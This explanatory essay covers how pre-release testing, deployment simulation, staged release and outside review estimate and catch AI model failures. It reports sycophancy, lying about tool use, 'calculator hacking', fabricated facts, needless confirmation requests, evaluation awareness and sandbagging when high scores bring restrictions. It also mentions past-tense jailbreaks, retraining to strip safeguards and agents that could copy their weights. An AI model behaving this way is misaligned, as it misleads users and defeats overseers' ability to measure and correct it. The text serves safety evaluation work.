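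Restoring the old model did not help anyone who had quit a job or ended a relationship on ChatGPT's encouragement that weekend. The number of such people is unknown, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a tiny rate would matter. If 200 million used the update and one in 100,000 made a serious mistake because of it, that would be 2,000 people.

Those people would also be harder to help than HMRC's claimants. HMRC knew whose payments it had stopped, so it could write to them, count them and pay them back. OpenAI has no list of people who took bad advice, and many of them would not know that the advice was bad or that an update had caused it.

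The quick withdrawal also depended on the flattery being obvious. A slightly less sycophantic model might have drawn few complaints and stayed in use for months with good ratings.

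## Estimating from tests how often a model will misbehave in use

OpenAI had no launch test for flattery when it released the GPT-4o update. But even when a developer tests for a fault and doesn't find it, the released model can still show that fault thousands of times a day, because users send a popular chatbot far more requests than testers can.

### What a clean result allows

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test conversations and finds no failures. If each conversation has a chance p of failure, independent of the others, the chance that n conversations in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A cautious reviewer can ask how high p could be before a clean result became surprising, meaning less than 5% likely. The limit is where

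(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the reasoning to the medical statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who set it out in 1983.

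For a service with 100 million conversations a day, the rule gives these limits:

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |

The true rate may be much lower than the limit, or even zero. But to bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million clean tests, as many as the service has conversations in three days. A single failure in testing raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Fewer tests are needed if the developer accepts a lower level of confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the exact formula to software that controls a simulated robot, needs about 45 clean runs to put the failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. At 95% confidence it would need 59.

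A test that finds no failures is stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur's formulas show this for AdvBench, a safety benchmark with 520 prompts. Suppose a reviewer thinks a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 answers with none harmful, the probability that the rate is 1% falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability of the higher rate falls only to 44%.

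Skilled attackers can learn more than a benchmark would show, and from fewer attempts. Kaur gives the example of a red team whose method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A benchmark for a harm with a rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence. But a method that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often provides no evidence of whether a model is safe, however high its success rate.

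The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent and representative of real use. If a developer produces 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 situations 100 times each, the prompts may provide little more information than 100 tests, which would put the upper limit on the failure rate near 3% instead of 0.03%.

### Kinds of failure nobody has seen yet

Testers usually find some failures, fix them, and then want to know how likely the next conversation is to contain a kind they have never seen. They can use the Good-Turing estimate, a classic method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that biologists use to judge how many species they have missed. Testers count the kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once and divide by the number of tests. When many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared at all. If 12 kinds have appeared once in 10,000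 conversations, the chance that the next one contains a new kind is about 0.12%.

Developers tend to check such an estimate as they go and stop testing when it looks low enough, so they are likely to stop when it is low by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks. On records of real sessions with coding agents, this limit was tighter than one based on Good-Turing, even when the Good-Turing limit made no allowance for repeated checking. The paper also adapts the method for cases where test tasks differ from real ones in a known way, and for automated graders that make mistakes.

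The method estimates an upper limit on how often new kinds of failure occur, but not how serious they are, which may matter more to a developer. A new kind of failure that appears once in 100,000 sessions could be a badly named file or a deleted database.

### Three ways in which tests differ from use

The evaluation gap would remain even if developers could run unlimited tests. Bengio and colleagues write that developers of general-purpose AI cannot yet give the kind of quantified assurance against harmful behaviour that mature safety-critical industries often must give. Their evidence and newer studies suggest three reasons why failure rates can differ between tests and use.

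Tests cover only a small part of what people do with a model. For example, researchers got past some models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense, so a tester who used only the present tense would have thought those models safe. In another study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as agreeing with false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed.

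*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their models. Such a list would be hard to complete, because what a frontier model can do depends on the prompt, the tools it has and the other software it works with.

Benchmarks also favour tasks that are cheap to run and easy to grade automatically. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) instead gave an AI agent the long, realistic job of building a simple iPhone app and getting it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, but it made up a phone number for Apple's review form. A test of coding skill would probably not have included that form. Still, one invented number in one attempt is compatible with any rate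 from about 5% to 100%, so this kind of test can reveal a behaviour but cannot measure how common it is.

The second difference is that developers choose many test prompts because they are hard. OpenAI keeps a set of real requests that made earlier models misbehave, and it reports how often each new model fails on them. This is a sensible way to check whether a known weakness remains, but it is much less useful for estimating how often failures occur in use. That also depends on how many users send such requests and how the model handles ordinary ones.

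OpenAI researchers compared how often models gave unsafe answers in tests and in real use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). On hard test prompts about violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 gave unsafe answers 1.8% of the time and its successor, GPT-5.1, 4.1% of the time. In real use, the rate fell from 35.2 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5 to 19.7 for GPT-5.1. On extremism, neither model failed any of the hard prompts, but the rate in use rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000.

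The third difference is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If the model then behaves better than usual, the tests will underestimate how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it treats as real. In 10,000 tests, it treats 100 as real and misbehaves about once, so the developer estimates a rate of 0.01%. If it treats 95% of users' conversations as real, its rate in use will be 0.95%, 95 times the estimate. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

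Models are good at recognising tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or a real user. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, and misidentified 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The format often revealed that a transcript came from a test, for instance when a prompt read like an exam question or asked for a file called "solution.py".

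A model that can spot a test when asked may not consider the possibility otherwise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore measures prompted and unprompted awareness separately. Unprompted awareness is less common. In the alignment tests that Williams and colleagues ran, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. The UK study adds that some awareness may be unavoidable, because nobody yet uses AI in many of the riskiest situations, so a model placed in one could reasonably suspect a test.

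Researchers disagree more about how much knowing they are being tested changes models' behaviour. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on ability tests after being told that a high score would restrict their use. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that the ability to recognise a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition.

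A high recognition rate therefore doesn't prove that a test result is wrong, but reviewers can't tell how wrong it might be. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned that it was in a test. That decision was reasonable, since the model could have scored well either because it was safe or because it had noticed it was being tested.

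### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce all three problems by testing new models on conversations that users had already had with older ones. They call this deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
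3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Count the known kinds with an automated grader, and use the rates as a forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare.

The prompts in a simulated deployment come from real users, so they look real, vary as much as actual use does, and have not been picked for difficulty. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

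The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and nine concerned honesty and similar problems, such as inventing web search results.

#### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For example, if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might have been 15 or about 7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

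| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

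The simulation did well at predicting whether a problem would get better or worse. When a content category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for OpenAI's hard prompts. The sample is small, and three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed any prompt and the test therefore gave no direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10.

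Williams and colleagues had also predicted that the simulation would beat a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did not beat it overall. For GPT-5.4, it scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better.

They point out that the simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Part of this pattern is arithmetic. A forecast of no change is hard to beat when the rate changes by less than a factor of 1.5, because it must then be within that factor of the truth, and it must be badly wrong when the rate changes a lot. A developer also can't know before launch which categories will change.

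Even so, a forecast of no change misses every increase. The rate of lying about tools more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. For a launch decision, predicting that increase may make up for several mediocre forecasts in categories where the rate barely changed.

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. It later corrected two mistakes, one of which had made the forecast of no change look worse than it was. The simulation had no clear advantage over that forecast in any of the three versions. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

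#### The worst miss

Calculator hacking is OpenAI's name for a behaviour, first seen in GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall steeply, to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but it tripled to 35.2.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations now matched those in actual use, any large remaining error had to come from the simulated environment. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations to measure how much the change in conversations mattered. The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. Without the error it introduced, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

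The researchers suspect the main problem was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the software that serves users. OpenAI has since fixed this mismatch. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search may return something different a few weeks later. The diagnosis is encouraging because a software mismatch is easier to fix than a change in what users want, but only forecasts for later models can show whether the fix worked.

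Conversations also change while a model is in use. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. Some of this weekly variation came from OpenAI's own adjustments, such as new system prompts. The researchers had drawn on long periods of past traffic, and now think the most recent weeks might have given better forecasts.

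#### What the simulation left out

The researchers excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, along with temporary chats, conversations with attached files, OpenAI employees, and ChatGPT Enterprise customers. They also excluded Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and all traffic from software that other companies build on its models. The forecasts therefore describe ordinary ChatGPT conversations. They provide little evidence about agents that edit files or send messages, whose failures can do more damage than a bad answer.

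Agents are difficult to replay because a coding agent may use hundreds of tools in one task, and letting an unreleased model use them on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model that compared simulated sessions with real ones mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could also consult the original session, a copy of the code and a record of past tool responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

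The simulation also depends on its grader, a version of GPT-5. The same grader measures both the forecast and the outcome, so a fault it misses will be absent from both, and the forecast will look accurate. For several categories, the grader relies on the model's written reasoning, which may not always show what the model is doing. Flattery, the fault in the GPT-4o update, was not one of the 20 categories, though the search for new kinds of misbehaviour might have found it.

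That search has succeeded once so far, when the researchers ran it on a simulated launch of GPT-5.1 and found calculator hacking. This was a retrospective test on a fairly common behaviour, so it shows little about rarer ones. OpenAI says the simulation can't measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including an example.

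Outsiders can't repeat the study, because only OpenAI has the conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), two members of the team tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were usually within a factor of about three of the real rates, which is good given the age of the conversations. But in the six categories most closely related to agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. An outside auditor could use WildChat to check a chatbot's ordinary conversation, but would need newer public data to check an agent.

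### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same request. It might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once, so a tester who tries the request once will almost certainly record it as safe. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, estimates the probability that each request produces the bad behaviour. It then uses the highest probabilities found in a small test to predict the highest probability among many more requests.

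They found that these extreme probabilities grow in a regular way. If the worst request in a set of n has probability Q, then −log Q shrinks by roughly the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. In this invented example, it shrinks by a third:

| Number of requests | −log₁₀ Q | Chance that the worst request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
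| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who tested 1,000 requests would see only the first two rows, and probably no failures. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to the later rows.

The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to help decide where to test further, but it means the true value for the last row of the table could be anywhere from 1 in 6 to 1 in 600. Across all their settings for this task, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are worse than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe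 model.

A harmful answer that is unlikely on any single request can also become likely over many requests. If users send 100,000 requests and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a single request with fewer tries. The researchers alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, then weight each of its answers by how likely the original is to give it compared with the copy. Suppose the copy gives a harmful answer in 100 of 500 tries, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The estimated rate for the original is 100 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, testing the original 500 times would produce no harmful answers about 95% of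 the time.

These methods can estimate rarer behaviour than deployment simulation can, but someone must define the behaviour first. The test requests must also resemble what users send. Jones and colleagues drew both their small test and their large one from the same collection of computer-written requests, and did not study what happens when users send something different. Real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimated rates for that selection.

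### Old limits and new ones

Tests of public algorithms have many of these problems too. A pilot of a few thousand benefit claims can miss a rare fault for the same reason that 10,000 clean conversations can. Amsterdam's welfare model received a different mix of cases in use than in training, and Ofqual tested its grading model with better student rankings than teachers could supply. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026), a review of 28 deployments, includes an algorithm that American hospitals used to detect sepsis. It had done well in its developer's tests, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients.

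Chatbot developers can replay a million old conversations without affecting anyone, whereas HMRC could not have learned from old files how parents would respond to a 73-question form. This advantage is limited because OpenAI simulated only one reply in each conversation. A user's next message depends on that reply, and harm can build up over many messages. The researchers also tried simulating several turns, but in early experiments this did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

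Two of the limits are new. Ofqual's formula produced the same grades whether a statistician was testing it or an exam board was using it, although people could react to it, for example by submitting generous grades. A frontier model can behave differently when it is being tested, so its developer has to show that its behaviour in tests matches its behaviour in use. Testing with realistic conversations helps, but it can't cover dangerous situations that have never come up in real use.

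The other new limit is that people will use a model in ways that no earlier record contains. A welfare algorithm may receive more claims or different claimants, but every case is still a claim. When a chatbot becomes able to run a company's accounts, people will ask it to, and conversations with its predecessor will include few such requests or none. Collecting more old conversations would not help. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from a series of fairly similar models and don't show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. A developer has no representative sample of new uses until people start using the model.

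## Catching failures with staged release, and when review before launch has worked

England's exam grades, Amsterdam's Smart Check, MiDAS and Robodebt are well known because they failed. Anyone who studies only failures will find a flawed or ignored review every time, even if reviews elsewhere stop nine out of ten bad systems. They will usually find a warning too, but people also object to good proposals, so a warning alone doesn't show that a proposal is bad.

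Suppose reviewers examine 100 systems, of which 20 would cause serious harm. They warn about 16 of the 20 harmful systems and 40 of the 80 harmless ones. An inquiry into the failures would find that reviewers had warned about 80% of them, which would look bad for the officials who approved the launches. But only 16 of the 56 systems that drew warnings were harmful, so a warning before launch should have raised an official's estimate of the risk only from 20% to 29%. That increase is a good reason to examine a system more closely, though weak grounds for cancelling it.

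### A police tool that never launched

West Midlands Police has had an ethics committee since 2019. Its members include academics, lawyers and other outsiders who advise on the force's data projects, but the chief constable can ignore their advice.

In November 2019 the committee considered a tool from the National Data Analytics Solution, a project the force ran with Home Office money. The tool predicted which people already known to the police would commit their first serious violent offence with a gun or knife within two years. On past data, 54% of the people it flagged in the West Midlands and 74% of those it flagged in West Yorkshire had gone on to commit such an offence, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019). The developers called the tool nearly ready for use.

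The figures were wrong. By spring 2020 the developers had found coding errors that made the tool unusable, according to their exchange with the committee in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020). Someone from the police side later said in an interview that the true West Midlands figure was "much, much less" than 54%. An internal evaluator had already examined the method and results, but the recommendations in the briefing were about tuning the model and didn't mention any errors.

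The committee could hardly have found a coding error by reading a briefing paper, but it had objected that even 54% was not good enough. In July 2020 the developers returned with a revised version that focused on the 100 people with the highest predicted risk, and the committee voted unanimously to advise rejecting it. According to the minutes, also published as the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020), it did so because the developers had not explained how the tool would improve on existing decisions, why its accuracy was sufficient, or how they would protect young people from unjust interventions.

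The project did not go ahead. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2022), the developers paused it because it included predictive analytics, and they later brought the committee a separate violent crime tool that made no predictions.

How much credit the committee deserves is less clear. *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 26 people and concluded that the committee's concerns were part of the reason the project stopped. Oswald chairs the committee, but a police interviewee gave a similar account. The developers found the errors themselves, but the committee's persistent questions may have helped keep the tool out of use while the developers were still checking it.

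The committee's other votes that July illustrate the problem of false alarms. It advised on seven projects and approved none as presented. It recommended rejecting one, making major amendments to two and minor ones to another, and asked for more information about the other three. If any of the seven had later failed, an inquiry would have found a concern in the minutes. The strength of the advice was more informative than the presence of a concern, since the committee recommended rejection only once.

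### Corrections, and a decline that drew no comment

Review can also improve a system without stopping it. West Midlands Police now uses a chatbot to handle calls to 101, the non-emergency police number. After members of the ethics panel, as the committee is now called, raised concerns, the force made the chatbot tell callers that they were not talking to a real person and let them bypass it and speak to a human. These examples come from the panel's own report, *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*, so they probably show its work in a favourable light.

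Oswald and colleagues describe a more mixed case, a model that predicts which known offenders will move on to high-harm crime. The committee persuaded the force to remove records of stop and searches that found nothing. Later, an internal evaluation covering September 2021 to April 2022 found that the model was right about only 38% of the people it flagged, a lower share than in its initial testing. The force gave the evaluation to the committee, but the minutes record no comment on the fall.

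The model's overall accuracy was still 92%, which may have made the problem easy to overlook. The published figures imply that about 54 in every 1,000 offenders moved on to high-harm crime. Of those 1,000, the model would have flagged about 107, 41 of them correctly. Most of its correct predictions were for people it did not flag. No review before launch could have measured this decline, because it happened afterwards. The force found the decline by retesting the model, then rebuilt it, and early results were much better.

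Written impact assessments can be too vague to help. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) found that a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews contained little about why the tool might have undesirable effects. It also cites Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du, who read a partly disclosed Chinese report on the algorithm that ranks popular searches on Weibo, a social network. They found the report so general that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed its contents. These examples are too few to show how good impact assessments usually are, and even a detailed one may change nothing.

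### How to estimate how often review works

A researcher would need to start with every system that an agency proposed over several years, including the unremarkable ones, and record what reviewers predicted before anyone knew the results. The researcher would then record what the agency changed, whether it launched each system, and how much harm followed. West Midlands Police is unusually helpful in publishing most of its committee's papers, but Oswald and colleagues found no public document that systematically records whether the force followed the committee's advice.

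Even complete records would not show what a cancelled system would have done. Developers could test a prediction tool by having it score new cases, hiding the scores so that no one acts on them, and checking the predictions later. For other systems, an agency could randomly assign some proposals to a fuller review and compare the results. The agency would need many proposals, because serious failures are uncommon and one large failure could account for most of the total harm.

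Without such a comparison, nobody can say whether review prevents most failures or very few. An agency can still limit the damage from the failures that review misses.

### Staged release, step by step

In a staged release, an agency or company deploys a system in limited steps and takes each one only if the last went well. The procedure has five parts:

1. Cap the number of cases, so that an unexpected fault affects few people.
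2. Choose measures of harm as well as success, such as the number of eligible families who lose a payment.
3. Decide in advance what result would stop the release.
4. Check individual cases, including those of people who never replied or complained.
5. Raise the cap only after enough results have arrived, and keep checking.

HMRC followed much of this procedure when it restarted its child benefit checks in March 2026. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC opened at most 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff had handled every case. Staff called and texted claimants to offer help and find out whether they understood the process. HMRC asked for two kinds of evidence instead of four and added ferry and rail records to the travel data. It raised the cap on new enquiries to 100 a week in the second half of April.

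A low cap achieves little without the other steps. HMRC's first rollout also began slowly, with about 2,000 enquiries in its first seven weeks. HMRC had no direct measure of claimants' experience, and it sped up after taking about 500 calls from them. If those early cases resembled the rest, about 1,200 of the 2,000 families were eligible or had a job in the UK. Carefully checking 50 cases would probably have revealed the problem before HMRC suspended payments to another 20,000 families.

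The National Audit Office gives no numerical stopping rule for the second rollout, but one is easy to construct. In HMRC's pilot, 39% of the enquiries concerned eligible families. In the first rollout, 59% of the claimants turned out to be eligible or to have a UK job. Suppose HMRC had decided to pause if at least 25 of 50 cases were wrong in this way. It would then have paused about 92% of the time if the error rate matched the first rollout's, and about 7% of the time if it matched the pilot's.

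If HMRC applied that rule to each week's cases separately, a process as good as the pilot would still have about a 54% chance of triggering a pause within ten weeks. Judging four weeks' cases together, with the same limit of half, would reduce both kinds of mistake to less than 1%. But a bad process would then run for longer before HMRC stopped it.

Results also take time. Claimants in the second rollout had a month to reply before HMRC suspended their payments, so cases opened in one week could take more than a month to settle. When HMRC doubled the cap in April, it had been opening enquiries for about seven weeks, and the reply deadline had passed for fewer than half of the families it had contacted. An agency that raises a cap quickly can therefore have much less evidence than the number of opened cases suggests.

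### What a small stage can and cannot reveal

Fifty cases are enough to find a fault that affects half of them, but far too few to find a rare one. The table uses the same arithmetic as the rule of three to compare HMRC's original cap with a chatbot company's release of a new model to 1% of its users, who have a million conversations a day.

| How often the fault occurs | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Time at 50 cases a week | Time at 1 million conversations a day |
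|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | less than a week | 3 seconds |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 weeks | 26 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 60 weeks | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 6,000 weeks (115 years) | 7 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | 11,500 years | 30 days |

HMRC can usually accept this limit. A fault that affects one case in 100,000 would probably not have appeared in the whole first rollout, and HMRC could repay any family it did affect. The same rate would produce 1,000 failures a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations.

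A more practical problem for HMRC is that small groups supply few cases. Claimants in Northern Ireland made up about 3.5% of the first rollout. At that rate, 50 cases a week would include fewer than two of them, and HMRC would need about 17 weeks to collect 30. HMRC excluded all Northern Ireland claimants at first, then readmitted those who had travelled anywhere except Ireland. The exclusion protected people from a known fault, but it meant HMRC could not tell from the first weeks whether the new process worked for them.

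HMRC also can't keep the cap this low forever. It had planned to find about 75,000 ineligible claims over five years, but at 100 cases a week it would open only about 26,000 enquiries in that time. Some incorrect payments will continue while the cap stays low. That seems acceptable for the first few months, given what happened in 2025, but a finance officer could reasonably ask when the cap will be raised.

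### Gradual release and monitoring for frontier models

A company that runs a frontier model on its own computers can release it gradually and, going by the table, would learn much faster than HMRC. But a person at HMRC can examine every case in a stage of 50, while nobody can read a million conversations a day. The company has to rely on automated graders, complaints and ratings, so a fault may occur many times before anyone recognises it.

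A slower release of the flattering GPT-4o update would not have helped if OpenAI had kept judging the update by users' approval. OpenAI would have needed a rule for stopping the release based on something else, such as how often the model praised a plan that an independent reader thought was bad.

After release, a company can run graders on a random sample of conversations to estimate how often known problems occur. It can also collect incident reports from users or other companies describing harm they have noticed. These reports can reveal kinds of failure the graders don't cover, but like the appeals in Michigan, they are poor evidence of how common a failure is, since 50 reports could represent 50 failures or 50,000.

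The two methods work better together. When an incident report describes a new kind of failure, the company can write a grader for it and search recent conversations to estimate how often it happens. It can then decide whether to fix the model, restrict it or withdraw it. Neither method will catch much of the harm that takes months to develop if the company looks only at single conversations.

### Assessors who stay inside the company

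Outside experts have usually tested a model for a short period before its release. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a different arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

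OpenAI's arrangement, announced in November, includes METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Continuing access could help catch failures that a single review cannot. An assessor who stays after approval may notice that the company has dropped a safeguard, as HMRC dropped its upfront payroll check. The assessor could also learn that testers felt uneasy about an update and ask what the company did about it. The West Midlands committee meets every three months and depends largely on papers the police bring, so it would have more trouble learning of either.

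These arrangements are too new to judge by results. A right to publish is weaker than a power to stop a release, and if a company asks to delay publication, a warning may come out after the launch it concerns. METR works with both companies, which should help it compare their practices, but anything it tends to overlook could go unnoticed at both. A useful sign in a year would be a published report that criticised a model or safeguard, followed by a change that outsiders could verify.

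### When the first stage is already too late

Staged release makes the first users test subjects, often without their agreement. The families in HMRC's second rollout did not volunteer, and most of the benefit goes to taxpayers and to the families HMRC contacts later. However, a full launch would expose everyone to the same unknown faults. A stage is easier to justify when any damage is small and the organisation can repair it. HMRC improved on its first rollout by letting payments continue while families replied. Its record on compensation is less reassuring, since by April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 for the first rollout, an average of about £63.

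Some systems produce results too slowly for staged release. The violence prediction tool forecast what people would do over two years, so the police would have had to wait two years to check its first predictions properly. If officers had intervened in the meantime, nobody could have told whether a person who stayed out of trouble had been a false positive or had responded to the intervention. Tests on old data were the only quick evidence, so a coding error in those tests was especially serious.

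A trial also can't settle a question of law or principle, such as whether Robodebt's averaging was lawful or whether Amsterdam should score every welfare applicant to find a few frauds.

Staged release is harder when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who has a copy can run the model. Once the weights are published, the company cannot reduce the number of users, restore an earlier version or force people to install a correction. Offering the model as a hosted service first would reveal many ordinary faults. But anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the company cannot watch or stop them. Some hosted services also let users retrain a model, but the company can withdraw that option. Before it publishes the weights, the company has to test for itself how easily retraining removes the safeguards.

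Gradual release is equally unsuited to harm that nobody can undo, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon, because a rule that stops the release after the first such event acts too late. Reviewers have to look for earlier signs, such as whether the model can give the necessary help and whether skilled attackers can get past its safeguards. Clean test results can't prove that a rare catastrophe won't happen, but testing can find a dangerous ability before release.

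A company's own staff may use a new model to write code or run experiments before any customer sees it, and an agent with access to internal systems could do damage there. Releasing the model first to a small group of employees can catch ordinary faults. But an agent that could copy its own weights or weaken the company's security needs a review involving outside assessors before even employees use it.
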